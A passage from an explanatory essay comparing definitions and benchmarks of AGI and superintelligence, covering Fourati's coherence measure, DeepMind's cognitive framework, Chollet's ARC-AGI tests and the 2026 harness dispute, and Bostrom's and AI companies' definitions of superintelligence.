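Suppose a system gets full marks in nine of the ten domains and zero in long-term memory storage, for an average of 90%. It could be the best mathematician and writer in the world and still not remember its colleagues from one day to the next. It would fail any rule that requires at least the human median in every domain. It might pass as Competent or better under the Levels of AGI, if "most" tasks is enough and memory has no special status.

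Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example and recommend publishing a system's scores in all ten domains alongside the total. Their definition is stricter than the average suggests, because a system needs 100% to be AGI and can't get there with a zero in any domain. The danger is in treating a high total as close enough. Khoja's threshold of 95 does rule out the forgetful system, which would need half marks for memory storage even with full marks elsewhere. But avoiding hallucinations is worth only four points, so a system that constantly invented facts but was otherwise perfect could score 96 and pass.

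Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different calculation that penalises weak domains. An ordinary average lets a strength make up fully for a weakness. Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*:

average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten domain scores. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the scores' product. At −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even more. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

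The table shows the results of this method for two invented systems and Fourati's own results for the real ones. He used a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the current figure.

| System | Ordinary average | Fourati's measure | Lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks in nine domains, zero in memory storage | 90% | about 38% | 0% |
| 60% in every domain | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 24% | 0% |
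| GPT-4 | 27% | 7% | 0% |

A system with brilliant abilities but no lasting memory scores far above a system that is mediocre at everything on the ordinary average, but well below it on Fourati's measure. Which of them is closer to AGI depends on whether "general" means having many strengths or having no serious gaps. The second reading fits the word better, but an employer would often prefer the brilliant system and use external notes to make up for its lack of memory.

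Fourati's figures also depend heavily on how he handles zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A floor of 1% would have given about 39%. In one simulation, Fourati raises GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30%, which adds only three points to its ordinary average but lifts its geometric mean to about 55%.

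Fourati supports his 24% score for GPT-5 by noting that it is closer than 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence because percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, and a harder set of puzzles would have produced a lower figure without making GPT-5 any less general.

A simpler solution is to set a minimum for each ability. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes grouping tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and scoring a system by its worst result in each family. To reach a given level, the system must pass a separate threshold in every family. This prevents a strong result from making up for a weak one, but someone still has to choose the thresholds, and one badly designed test could keep a system at a lower level.

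### DeepMind's cognitive framework

The DeepMind framework of March 2026 also does not give a single total score. Burnell and colleagues divide mental ability into perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. They add problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others.

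Evaluators would first give the system a wide range of held-out tasks for each faculty. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. For each faculty, the evaluators would report the percentage of these people whom the system outperformed. The ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

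According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real settings, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. They prefer the 99th percentile to the top score because the top score depends on who is sampled. They also warn that even a good sample won't include the full range of human ability.

These percentiles aren't equivalent to those in the Levels of AGI. Morris and colleagues compare a system's programming with that of people who can program. The new baseline is a cross-section of adults, most of whom can't program. A system at the median of this baseline might therefore be well short of Competent at many specialised tasks.

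The framework and the Hendrycks definition would also treat memory differently. Developers often get around a model's poor long-term memory by giving it very long documents or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a false impression of generality. Burnell and colleagues would count built-in tools as part of the system. A product that saved notes about each user and consulted them reliably could therefore do well on DeepMind's memory tests, even though the underlying model still had the amnesia that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

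DeepMind's approach is better for deciding what a product can do, and the stricter approach is better for finding out what the model itself still lacks. DeepMind's approach seems preferable as a definition of AGI, since people use notebooks too, but a system's notes have to work as well as memory does. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that long documents can replace memory for work that builds up over days or weeks.

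Burnell and colleagues published the framework without results, which is its main weakness. The three profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. The team said that they lacked good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that they were working with academics to develop private ones. *Humanity's First Exam*, a later study of real models that three of the team helped to write, measures reliability on elementary tasks and does not profile the ten faculties.

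### The jagged profile

A jagged profile is a pattern of abilities far above human level in some areas and below it in others. GPT-5, for example, scored ten out of ten for mathematics and zero for storing memories. By late 2026 the strongest models had improved in many areas, but some of the unevenness remained.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find straightforward. One question was how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph had no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family of four related questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

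Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four questions in a row right about 89% of the time. The concentration of errors in vision is better evidence of jaggedness. A cognitive profile would show this concentration clearly, but it would be hard to detect from an overall score of 97%.

Jaggedness also exists within a single domain. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one question perfectly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. Such a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use, because users can't tell in advance which answers to check. Scoring a model separately in ten domains won't solve this problem, since each score is an average over many tasks.

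People have uneven abilities too, but they can often compensate for them. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of a student who procrastinates, gets a D on a midterm and then works twice as hard. This depends on metacognition, because the student has to notice the problem and change course. The paper presumes that AI's jaggedness is partly due to missing abilities of this kind. If so, metacognition may deserve much more weight than it gets as one of ten faculties, or in the Hendrycks definition, which doesn't give it a domain of its own.

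### Whether a theory of human differences applies to machines

CHC theory describes how people differ from one another, but Hendrycks and colleagues use it to decide which abilities a machine needs to count as AGI. The meaning of "general" changes too. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes that psychologists already had a definition of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the factor behind this pattern *g*. The "general" in AGI usually just means broad.

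These correlations make short tests useful for people. A psychologist can ask someone to repeat a string of digits backwards and learn something about how well they will follow complicated instructions, because earlier studies found that the two abilities go together, but they may not go together in a language model. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests might lack construct validity when the subject is a computer, meaning that the tests might not measure the abilities they are supposed to measure.

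Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many AI abilities correlate strongly with the amount of computing power used in training. This pattern slightly resembles *g*, but it may only mean that bigger models are better at most of the things researchers test. Correlations also can't show how memory storage relates to other abilities while every model scores zero on it, because a score that never varies can't correlate with another.

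Fourati relies more heavily on the human pattern. He argues that a severe weakness in one faculty should count against a system as a whole because human abilities depend on each other, with reasoning relying on working memory and learning on long-term memory. GPT-5's results don't fit this pattern well. It got full marks in mathematics but four out of ten for working memory and zero for memory storage, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. Its poor memory may still limit it on longer projects, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, but researchers would have to show this by testing it on such projects because they can't infer it from human psychology.

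Despite these objections, CHC can still serve a more modest purpose as a well-researched checklist of human abilities. If people can remember what happened yesterday and a machine can't, the machine doesn't match the range of human abilities, however the abilities relate to each other inside it. The checklist may have gaps, and Hendrycks and colleagues direct readers to psychologists who criticise CHC. Burnell and colleagues add that some human faculties may turn out not to matter for AI, and that AI systems may have mental processes that people lack, which a checklist of human abilities wouldn't include.

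A checklist doesn't justify weighting every domain equally or generalising from a few tasks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* argues that human intuitions about how an AI system's abilities carry over between tasks are "dramatically off the mark". Evaluators will therefore need many more tasks for each ability than a psychologist needs to test a person, including near-identical versions of the same task.

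## AGI as learning new skills as efficiently as people

A checklist of abilities shows what a system can do but not how it learned to do it. In principle, a developer could train a system to pass every item, and it might still fail at a task that isn't on the list. Some researchers therefore judge intelligence by how well a system performs on tasks it hasn't encountered before. Chollet goes further and judges it by how little help the system needs to learn them.

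### Universal intelligence

The best-known mathematical definition of machine intelligence comes from Legg and Marcus Hutter, who supervised his doctorate. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

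Here π is the agent, anything that takes actions and receives observations and rewards in return. Each μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. E contains every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards total no more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which Legg and Hutter measure as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

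The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits. An agent therefore can't make up for failing in simple environments by excelling in a few very complicated ones.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no procedure can find K(μ) for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those will run for a very long time without finishing, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which of them will ever finish. Υ also depends on the programming language used to measure length, so two researchers who chose different languages could rank the same two agents differently.

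The formula has two other limitations as a definition of AGI. It doesn't refer to human performance, so it doesn't set a score at which a system is as intelligent as a human. It also doesn't account for where an agent's abilities came from. An agent whose designers built in the solution to a game scores higher than one that has to learn the game, because the second agent loses some reward while it learns.

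### Chollet's definition

Chollet objected to this kind of scoring in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a developer can get a program to almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enough training data. Suppose a program and a person play a new card game equally well, but the program needed ten million practice hands and the person needed thirty. A test of skill would rate them as equals, but Chollet would say that the person had shown far more intelligence. According to The Decoder, he compares skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads.

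Chollet's own measure is roughly a ratio, calculated for each task. The numerator is how much of the solution the system had to work out beyond what its training supplied. The denominator is the relevant knowledge the system started with plus the relevant experience it gained while learning. A system therefore scores well if it works out a lot from little knowledge and experience. Chollet then averages over a stated range of tasks, giving more weight to the more valuable ones. The full version uses the same idea of shortest programs as Legg and Hutter's formula, so nobody can compute it exactly either.

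The hardest part to pin down is the knowledge a system starts with. Evolution gave people a good deal of it, and adults also have decades of experience when they take a test. A language model has been trained on a large part of the internet. Chollet therefore built puzzles that require only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea that objects persist. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, note that children typically have this knowledge before the age of four. If a puzzle needs nothing else, a vast memory should help little.

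Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions based on these puzzles. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

A system can meet either this definition or the one in OpenAI's Charter without meeting the other. If a machine couldn't do any paid work on the day it was switched on, but could learn accountancy, plumbing design or anything else from the same books and the same months of practice as a trainee, it would be AGI under ARC Prize's definition. It wouldn't meet the Charter's definition until it had learned enough. A system that does most of today's paid work better than people because its developers trained it on millions of examples of each task would meet the Charter's definition. But it would not be AGI under ARC Prize's definition if it needed another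 million examples every time the tax rules changed.

The words "any skill" set a very high standard. No individual could learn every human skill in a lifetime, so the system has to match the learning ability of people in general. "Acquire" also suggests that the system keeps what it learns, though none of the ARC tests check whether a system can still solve a puzzle the next day. "Efficiently" could refer to data, time, energy or money, and a system could be efficient by one of these measures but not another. Some critics would reject the emphasis on efficiency, arguing that a slow learner can still be intelligent.

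### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, appeared with Chollet's 2019 paper. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, that demonstrate an unstated rule. The solver has two attempts to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

A simple puzzle of this kind might show 4×4 grids with some cells blank, each next to a completed version. The solver compares them and notices that every row and column of a completed grid contains each of four colours once. The solver then uses that rule to fill in a final incomplete grid. People take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. Two people who tried the private test set scored 97% and 98%.

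For several years, results on the puzzles supported Chollet's argument. Developers trained language models on far more text between 2020 and 2024, but scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 to 5% for GPT-4o. Then in December 2024, OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but the test puzzles follow different rules, so o3 still had to work out each one.

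Chollet did not take this to mean that o3 was close to AGI. In a later post on Willison's blog, he described ARC-AGI-1 as the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. On this view, failing the test is very informative, much more so than passing it.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles take more steps to solve. A puzzle might contain several hollow shapes and a small key in one corner. The key shows that a shape with one hole should become red and a shape with two holes blue. A border in the examples shows which shapes this rule applies to. The solver has to find both rules and combine them. People take about five minutes per puzzle on average, and at least two members of the public solved each one.

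The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 93.8%. Competition entries, which must run offline on limited hardware, improved almost as fast. According to its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, ARC Prize set a target of 85% for 2026 and promised the Grand Prize to the top score because that was the contest's last year. On 4 December the foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25% on the private set. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls this the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that three other teams passed 85%.

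It is hard to know how much of this progress is intelligence in Chollet's sense, because the private puzzles closely resemble the public ones. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with leading models, perhaps unintentionally. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses these colours, but the foundation's prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or any colours. This is good evidence that Gemini was trained on many ARC puzzles, which is unsurprising for a famous public dataset, but not that it had seen the private answers. Still, practice on millions of similar puzzles counts as experience, which belongs in the denominator of Chollet's ratio, and the score doesn't account for it.

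Very small systems can also do moderately well. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger got 13% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a program that has no neural network and needs about 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle. Neither system could write a letter or plan a holiday, so a decent score on the puzzles shows little about generality by itself. It is stronger evidence when the same model can also do many other things.

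The competition entries also rely heavily on human design. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 87% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several copies of an open model write programs to transform the grids and test the programs on the examples, and another process inspects and revises their answers. Frieder credits the result to many separate choices about design and training, so the score clearly reflects some of his own intelligence.

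### ARC-AGI-3

The third test, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and has a few keys to press or cells to click. The player has to explore to learn what the keys do, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it.

The game cd82, for example, shows a bucket of paint and a small picture in the top left corner. One key turns the bucket and another pours the paint. A player eventually realises that the aim is to copy the picture, and that this requires lining up the bucket before dipping it. Later levels add complications, so a player who finished the first level without understanding this will struggle.

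The foundation took precautions against memorised solutions. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. Only 25 of the 135 games are public. Another 55 are semi-private. The foundation uses these to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are private and reserved for the competition. The hidden games are deliberately harder than the public ones and use different mechanics.

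### How the scoring works

An AI gets credit for finishing a level in few actions compared with people. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves. For each level:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the human baseline for that level. If the baseline is 20 actions and the AI takes 40, it scores (20/40)², or 25%, for the level. If it takes 100 actions, five times the baseline, it scores 4%. The foundation stops a run beyond that point, and an unfinished level scores zero.

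This version of the formula follows the official scoring software, as *VISTA* (2026) and *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describe it. The equation printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper also squares the 1.15, which would allow a score of 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on, for a total of 15. An AI that matched the baseline on the first four levels and took twice as many actions on the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 15, or 75%. If it never finished the fifth level, it would score 10/15, or about 67%, which is only about 8 percentage points less.

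An AI that uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline on a level earns the maximum score of 115% for that level, which can offset lower scores on other levels in the same game. Each game's score is capped at 100%, and the overall score is the average across games. An AI can therefore get a perfect total without matching people on every level.

The human baseline is harder to match than it sounds because it leaves out people who got stuck. The foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to try the games, with ten people for each game. It kept only games that at least two of them finished, which is what it means by saying that people can solve 100% of the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if their number was even. For a difficult final level, it may therefore rest on two or three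 good players.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so 100% is well above typical human performance. ARC Prize's definition doesn't specify which humans it means, but its test compares an AI with people who succeeded.

### The 2026 results

When the test launched, no leading model scored above 1%. In May the foundation examined 160 games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models often identified what individual actions did but didn't combine these observations into a theory of the game. In the game cd82, Opus identified by its sixth move that one key turned the bucket and another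 poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to aim first.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 suggested that a key-matching game might be Breakout, the arcade game with a paddle and bricks. Sometimes a model finished a level despite misunderstanding the game, and this success reinforced the mistake. Opus finished the first level of another game while wrongly assuming that clicking would teleport its character, then spent the second level clicking to no effect.

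These are failures of the ability Chollet wants to measure, which made the low scores persuasive. But within six months, the best models scored close to the maximum. The table shows results on the semi-private games. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The provider adapter also preserves its private reasoning.

| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
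|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | Not reported |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not reported | 99.1% (probably) |
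| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two entries marked "probably" come from ARC Prize's results table, which doesn't list the harness. Faisal reports that Fable's 81.2% was the best score with the standard harness, so the higher scores for Fable and Carbon must come from a different harness, probably the adapter.

Progress was much more uneven outside the leading companies. In November, Inkling 2 Small, a smaller model from Thinking Machines, scored 82% on ARC-AGI-2 but under 3% on ARC-AGI-3. This suggests that the games in ARC-AGI-3 measure something that the older puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 don't, or that training on similar puzzles had raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score.

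Astra played differently from the models in May. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the state of play. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was pleased to see it working from explicit rules, having argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world. He thought the key question was how robust the ability would be elsewhere.

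By the foundation's measure, Astra learned these games more efficiently than people, but in September it still cost more per game. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to at most about $21 per game. Prices for AI tend to fall quickly, and Astra's higher-scoring runs were generally also cheaper because they took fewer moves.

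A more serious limitation for Chollet's purposes is that the action count starts at the first move of a new game, so it leaves out everything the model learned beforehand. If a developer had trained a model on a million invented games in the same format, the model might then learn the hidden ones in very few moves. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to keep such cases off its official leaderboard by concentrating on general-purpose models that nobody has prepared for the test. That helps, but the score still doesn't show how much relevant practice a model has had.

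### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI first complained about the harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed, so the company's researchers wondered why it struggled so much with simple puzzle games.

They found that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and ideas behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A 64×64 grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see no more than about 42 grids at once.

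OpenAI reran the public games with two changes. It kept the model's reasoning between moves, and when the conversation grew too long, it had the model summarise the earlier part instead of losing it. GPT-5.6's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that both settings are standard in its products and training, and that neither contains any information about the games. On this view, the official score measured how well the model could play with its memory artificially restricted.

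If the purpose is to compare an AI with people on equal terms, it seems unfair to withhold the memory it normally has. The human testers remembered why they had made their last move without being required to write it down.

The case against OpenAI is that a good enough harness can solve much of the problem for the model. In the foundation's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built. On another game it scored 0% with and without the harness. The Duke researchers had developed the harness on a few public games, and its strategies helped with some new games but not others. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, later reached 95% with GPT-5.6 on the public games. They, rather than the model, came up with the method their harness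 uses, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens in the game, and uses it to plan.

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) applies this argument to the September result. Her best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort. She also points out that many reports, including one by her own publication, exaggerated the improvement by comparing Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with GPT-5.6's 7.8% in the standard harness.

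Her title goes too far. OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 the same two features as the adapter in July, and it scored only 38.3% on easier games, while Astra scored 99.9% on harder ones. The adapter can't explain that difference, so most of it must come from the model. Astra also beat GPT-5.6 by 55 points when both used the standard harness. Constantin does show that Astra's score depends heavily on keeping its reasoning, as a person's presumably would.

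Chollet has largely accepted OpenAI's argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use. This distinction is sensible, since only harnesses made for the benchmark add human knowledge of the games. He admits that it creates "a potential parity issue", because each company's settings differ, but thinks this is acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

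Whether Anthropic or OpenAI has the better model on this test depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 by 11 points with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 appears to lead by about two with the adapters. The Decoder's headline compared scores from different sets of games. GPT-5.6's 38.3% came from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from the harder semi-private ones, so the two scores don't show which model was better.

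The adapter score seems more relevant to the question of AGI, since people will use Astra with its memory of its own reasoning intact. The standard score is still useful for comparing models under the same conditions and for showing how well each decides what is worth writing down.

### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", and its president spoke of an AGI era the same day. The organisation that built the test declined to say that Astra was AGI. This was consistent with its definition of AGI, which had never treated beating the games as sufficient. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, published months before Astra, sets human-level efficiency on the hidden games as the standard for beating the benchmark. It describes the ARC series as a way to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, with new tests expected as that gap changes.

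The games cover far less than "any skill a human can" acquire. Most take a few minutes, involve no language and don't require the player to learn anything from another person. A trainee nurse or carpenter learns over months or years, partly from other people, some of whom explain things badly. The games also give unusually clear feedback, because the player knows at once when a level is finished. Marcus expected Astra to do best where answers are easy to check and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

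Before Astra, Chollet and his colleagues had similarly argued that AI reasoning is reliable only where the training data covers the subject and the answers can be checked, whereas people can reason about things they know little about. Astra's success weakens the claim about training data, since the foundation designed the hidden games to be unlike anything public. It weakens the claim about checkable answers much less, because the player can easily tell when a game has been won.

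Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just the use of known ones. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" remained science fiction. By December, the foundation was citing an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that AI can work through open problems once someone has stated them formally. It sees coming up with the ideas as AI's remaining weakness.

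ARC-AGI-4 could change what the ARC tests measure. When o3 did well in 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI would have arrived once nobody could devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. The earlier tests all used tasks of that sort, and the foundation threw out any game that fewer than two of its ten testers could finish. Having a new idea can be easy, as when someone invents a game to keep a child busy, but having an important one is hard for almost everybody. If ARC-AGI-4 tests for easy ideas, failure would reveal another gap between AI and people. But most people would fail a test of important ideas, so a system could fail it too and still learn every ordinary skill as efficiently as they do.

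## What developers mean by superintelligence and "powerful AI"

A system could match ordinary human learning without ever having an important new idea in physics, since most people never have one. A superintelligence would have to do much better. The concept is older than the term AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". By this definition, the machine would have to beat the best person at every intellectual activity by a wide margin, including the best physicist at physics and the best novelist at writing novels.

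In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom relaxed Good's definition slightly, to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" allows a few gaps. "Humans" is vaguer than Good's wording, but Bostrom presumably still meant the best humans, since he had written in a 1998 paper of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

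Neither of them said how much better a system must be to qualify. David Chalmers, another philosopher, suggested in 2010 that a superintelligence should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. This conveys the scale he had in mind, but nobody has an intelligence test that works for both mice and humans.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

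Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of human thinking in under nine hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general areas. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, much as people are smarter than chimpanzees, which couldn't understand algebra even with a thousand years to think about it.

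Suppose a developer runs a million copies of an AI, each exactly as able as a competent adult. No single copy is a superintelligence, but the group might be. Bostrom compares a collective with existing groups as well as with individuals, so size alone wouldn't be enough. Amazon employs more than a million people and isn't a superintelligence. The copies would have some advantages over Amazon's staff, since they wouldn't sleep and might be able to share what one of them learned, but they would also all have the same blind spots.

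Large groups do best on problems that can be split into parts. If a tenth of a project must be done in sequence, even a million workers can't finish it more than ten times as fast as one. A million competent adults are therefore probably not a superintelligence. A million AI copies of such an adult might be, if each ran a thousand times faster and they pooled everything they learned, because the group could then master every profession within days. It is less clear whether the group would ever discover general relativity.

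A system that is superhuman only in mathematics would not be a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition. He says that a chess program doesn't qualify because it is clever in only one domain, and the same reasoning applies to mathematics. Mathematics is more useful than chess, so such a system might speed up a lot of other research, but that wouldn't make it general.

### OpenAI's use of "superintelligence"

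In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders described superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". This description depends on the definition of AGI and shares its problems. More concretely, they said that within ten years AI could exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their warning against applying similar standards to "technology far below this bar", though they didn't say where the bar was.

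Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", but he didn't define the term. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* commits the company to keeping powerful systems "subject to human control". This is a condition on how OpenAI should build superintelligence rather than a definition of it, since a system that escaped human control could still be superintelligent.

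### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, avoids both terms. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that "AGI" was imprecise and had gathered too much science-fiction baggage, and proposed "powerful AI" instead. His definition has more parts than any other company's:

| Property | What Amodei requires |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing |
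| Tools | Everything a person has when working remotely, such as text, audio, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet |
| Autonomy | Can take on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and do them alone, asking for clarification as a smart employee would |
| Body | None, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer |
| Number and speed | The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed |
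| Cooperation | Copies can work separately or together, and some may specialise |

Amodei summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people, and more if they worked longer hours. The definition therefore combines all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence. The quality it requires is fairly modest by comparison, but the number and speed of the copies make up for this. The standard is a human one, a Nobel Prize winner, and "most relevant fields" leaves room for large gaps.

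Because the definition includes the number of copies and their speed, a system with every other property wouldn't count as powerful AI if its developer had only enough chips to run a hundred slow copies. It would count once more chips arrived. This is awkward if the aim is to define a kind of mind, but sensible if the aim is to predict effects on the world, because a hundred geniuses wouldn't change the world in the way that a country of them might.

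Anthropic hasn't always used the same standard. In March 2025 it told the US government to expect AI with abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei imagined 50 million people, all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". A system that matched a typical Nobel Prize winner would meet the first standard but fall well short of the second.

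### Meta, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg had no pithy definition of AGI in 2024, but in July 2025 he told investors that Meta defined superintelligence as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way". In an open letter the same day, he promised everyone "personal superintelligence" that would know them well and help them reach their own goals, perhaps through a pair of glasses. He contrasted this with companies that wanted to automate all valuable work centrally.

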